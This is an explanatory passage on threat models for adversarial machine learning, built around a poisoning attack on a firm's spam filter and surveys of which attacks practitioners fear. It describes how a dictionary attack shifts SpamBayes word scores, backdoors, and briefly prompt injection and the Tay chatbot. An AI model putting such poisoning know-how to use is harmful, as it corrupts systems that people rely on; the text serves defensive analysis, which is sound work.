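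Barreno's group allowed for some errors being more serious than others by giving the attacker and the defender each a cost for every possible labelling of every input. Gilmer and colleagues left these costs out of their scheme for simplicity, although they pointed out that losing an important e-mail is worse than receiving spam and that designers of spam filters already take this into account. This seems to be the older concern that later work neglected most, since even the critics of the perturbation papers treated all errors as equally serious.

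Norms partly capture the cost of attacking. In 2005, Lowd and Meek assigned a cost to each change to a message. A norm does this more crudely, by giving changes to every pixel the same weight. This simplification matters because a defence can work by raising the attacker's costs. Gilmer and colleagues note that an imperfect malware detector may still be useful if it relies on features that are costly for the attacker to alter.

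Grosse and colleagues argued in 2023 that threat models should include costs explicitly. An attacker acts only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. A defender should pay for a defence only if it costs less than the damage multiplied by the chance of an attack. If a dictionary attack would cost the firm $10,000 and has a 2% chance of happening in a year, a defence that reliably stops it is worth at most $200 a year. The competitor only has to send a few long e-mails, so the expense of attacking would hardly deter it.

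### Filters that retrain

Spam filtering is a repeated contest between spammers and defenders. Biggio and Roli list three ways to respond to past attacks:

- detecting new attacks early, for example with decoy accounts that collect fresh spam
- retraining often
- having experts check the classifier's decisions

They add that in some applications such responses can work better than trying to prevent every future attack.

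Gilmer and colleagues give a spam filter as an example of a defence built for this kind of contest. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed it after noticing that many spammers deliberately misspelled words that filters associate with spam. The filter still made mistakes in the worst case, but it was useful because it stopped something that spammers were doing at the time.

By contrast, most perturbation papers tested a fixed model against an attacker who moves after the defender. The evidence for this is less direct than for the other omissions, because many papers on detecting adversarial examples or on black-box defences did not state whether the defender could respond to attacks already seen. Gilmer and colleagues assumed "for the sake of argument" that the defender could not, because that seemed the more common position.

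Retraining lets the attack into the firm's filter, but it is also how the firm repairs the filter. The amount of mail the firm loses depends on how quickly somebody notices the attack. At 50 extra lost messages a day, the firm loses 50 if it repairs the filter after one day and 350 if it waits a week.

Retraining on more mail may be a slow repair. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 101 attack messages raised a word's spam score from 0.09 to 0.91. Staff would have to rescue 92 genuine messages containing the word and mark them as ham before the score fell below 0.5. Deleting the 101 attack messages from the training set would restore the old score at once. Whoever classifies the attack should therefore ask whether the defender can find and remove bad training data, as well as how often the model retrains.

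Retraining can also go wrong without an attacker. One participant in the 2022 survey described a case resembling a poisoning attack, in which a badly configured filter made one family of malware so common in the data that the new model performed worse than the old one.

### The people and programs around the model

The harm an attack does depends partly on how people handle mail after the filter labels it. SpamBayes has an "unsure" label partly so that a person can check doubtful mail. If someone at the firm reads the spam folder every evening, an order wrongly marked as spam is delayed rather than lost. The same attack then does far less harm, but its classification entries for the perturbation, the label and the queries stay the same.

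Gilmer and colleagues apply this reasoning to a suggestion from Papernot's group that an attacker could alter a cheque so that a network reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the picture of the cheque with the transaction will see that they don't match, and the bank can reverse the payment. An ordinary forgery might serve the attacker better, since the picture would match the transaction.

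Academic papers mostly study models in isolation, as Grosse and colleagues observed in 2023, whereas companies build them into larger systems. Much of the security literature has the same gap, so the image experiments can't be its only cause.

Human review also has limits. After the attack, the firm's spam folder receives about 450 messages a day. Reading them at ten seconds each takes 75 minutes, and a tired reader may start to skim.

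Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, describe this problem in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions. Research they cite found that false alarms overload analysts and make them more likely to miss real threats, although one earlier study found that analysts did not regard false alarms as a main problem. In their own 25 interviews, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026, practitioners worried that relying on language models would lead them to miss attacks. The interviews were about using these models as tools and didn't measure how well reviewers catch a classifier's errors under attack, but they suggest that "a person checks the output" is too vague an entry for a classification.

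### What practitioners worried about

If the perturbation papers had matched the concerns of industry, practitioners should have ranked adversarial examples highly. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, put this to 28 organisations. At each one, they interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, who in some cases were the same person. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most:

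| Attack | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five others, including physical adversarial examples | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one too many, since each organisation was supposed to choose one attack. The extra answer doesn't affect the main result. Poisoning and backdoors together received 14 answers, seven times as many as adversarial examples.

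The researchers suggest that people were thinking about poisoning because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages. They also note that none of the organisations seemed to make physical products such as cars or drones, which may explain the zero for physical adversarial examples. The sample included no start-ups and consisted mostly of American and European organisations in security-sensitive fields.

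Few of the organisations could judge these attacks from experience. Only five said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and three said they already secured their machine-learning systems. One security analyst was more concerned about fraudulent e-mails and malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The ranking therefore reflects what people feared after hearing a list of attacks, and provides little evidence of which attacks happen.

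For a 2022 survey that covered actual incidents, Grosse and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to people who work with machine learning, and 139 answered. They first asked respondents about their most pressing security problems, before mentioning any particular attack. They then asked whether anyone had got around the respondents' systems, and finally how relevant respondents considered several attacks.

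In the open question, seven answers mentioned poisoning, three evasion and one model stealing. Far more mentioned ordinary security problems or worries about data. About 17% of participants reported at least one incident, but only five described an attack on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. In one of the poisoning cases, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Two of the evasion cases involved errors by self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

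Five incidents are too few to show which attack is more common. Still, poisoning was the most common worry but not the most common incident, which shows why worries are a poor substitute for a count. The sample also leaned towards English speakers in richer countries, and 35 of the participants were academics without industry experience. The researchers recruited partly through online groups, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose members probably know more about these attacks than most developers.

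People who dismissed poisoning or evasion attacks most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the necessary data. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues followed up by surveying 271 practitioners about who can reach their data and models. They found that all six attacks they studied were possible in practice, but that researchers often assumed the attacker could control an unrealistic share of the training data or make an unrealistic number of queries. Most published poisoning attacks would fail if the attacker could reach only 1% of a company's data. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed no more than that, although its messages were very long.

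More recent evidence is limited. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) modelled a survey on the 2020 interviews but had only 12 participants, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni message board. Participants educated in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while an education in machine learning made no significant difference. With so few participants, a few different answers could reverse either result.

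In interviews with a larger group, Thurner and colleagues left data poisoning and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model reads) off their list of risks because they wanted to discuss consequences rather than methods of attack. Participants kept bringing up such attacks anyway.

### Questions to add

In their 2018 paper on the law, Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed that researchers borrow DREAD, a method for ranking threats to software. It rates an attack by its damage, its reliability, how easy it is to carry out, how many users it affects and how easily an attacker could discover it. The success rate and query count in a perturbation paper give some indication of reliability and ease, but not of damage or the number of people affected. Siva Kumar and colleagues also recommend keeping logs that let investigators reconstruct an attack, which would help the firm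 find the messages it needs to delete.

Anyone who starts from a classification based on perturbations can add these questions. The right-hand column answers them for the firm's lost mail.

| Question | Lost mail |
|---|---|
| Can the attacker influence the training data, and how much of it? | Yes, about 1% of the messages |
| Who supplies the inputs that the model gets wrong? | The firm's customers |
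| What does each kind of error cost, and who pays? | A lost order costs the firm far more than a delivered spam message |
| What does the attack cost, and what does the attacker gain? | A few long e-mails, in return for a competitor's lost business |
| How soon can the defender notice the attack and undo it? | Within a day if customers complain, but only if staff can find the attack messages |
| Who checks the output before it does harm, and how much can they read? | Whoever reads the spam folder, at about 75 minutes a day |
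| Which records would let an investigator trace the errors to the attack? | A log of the messages used in each retraining |
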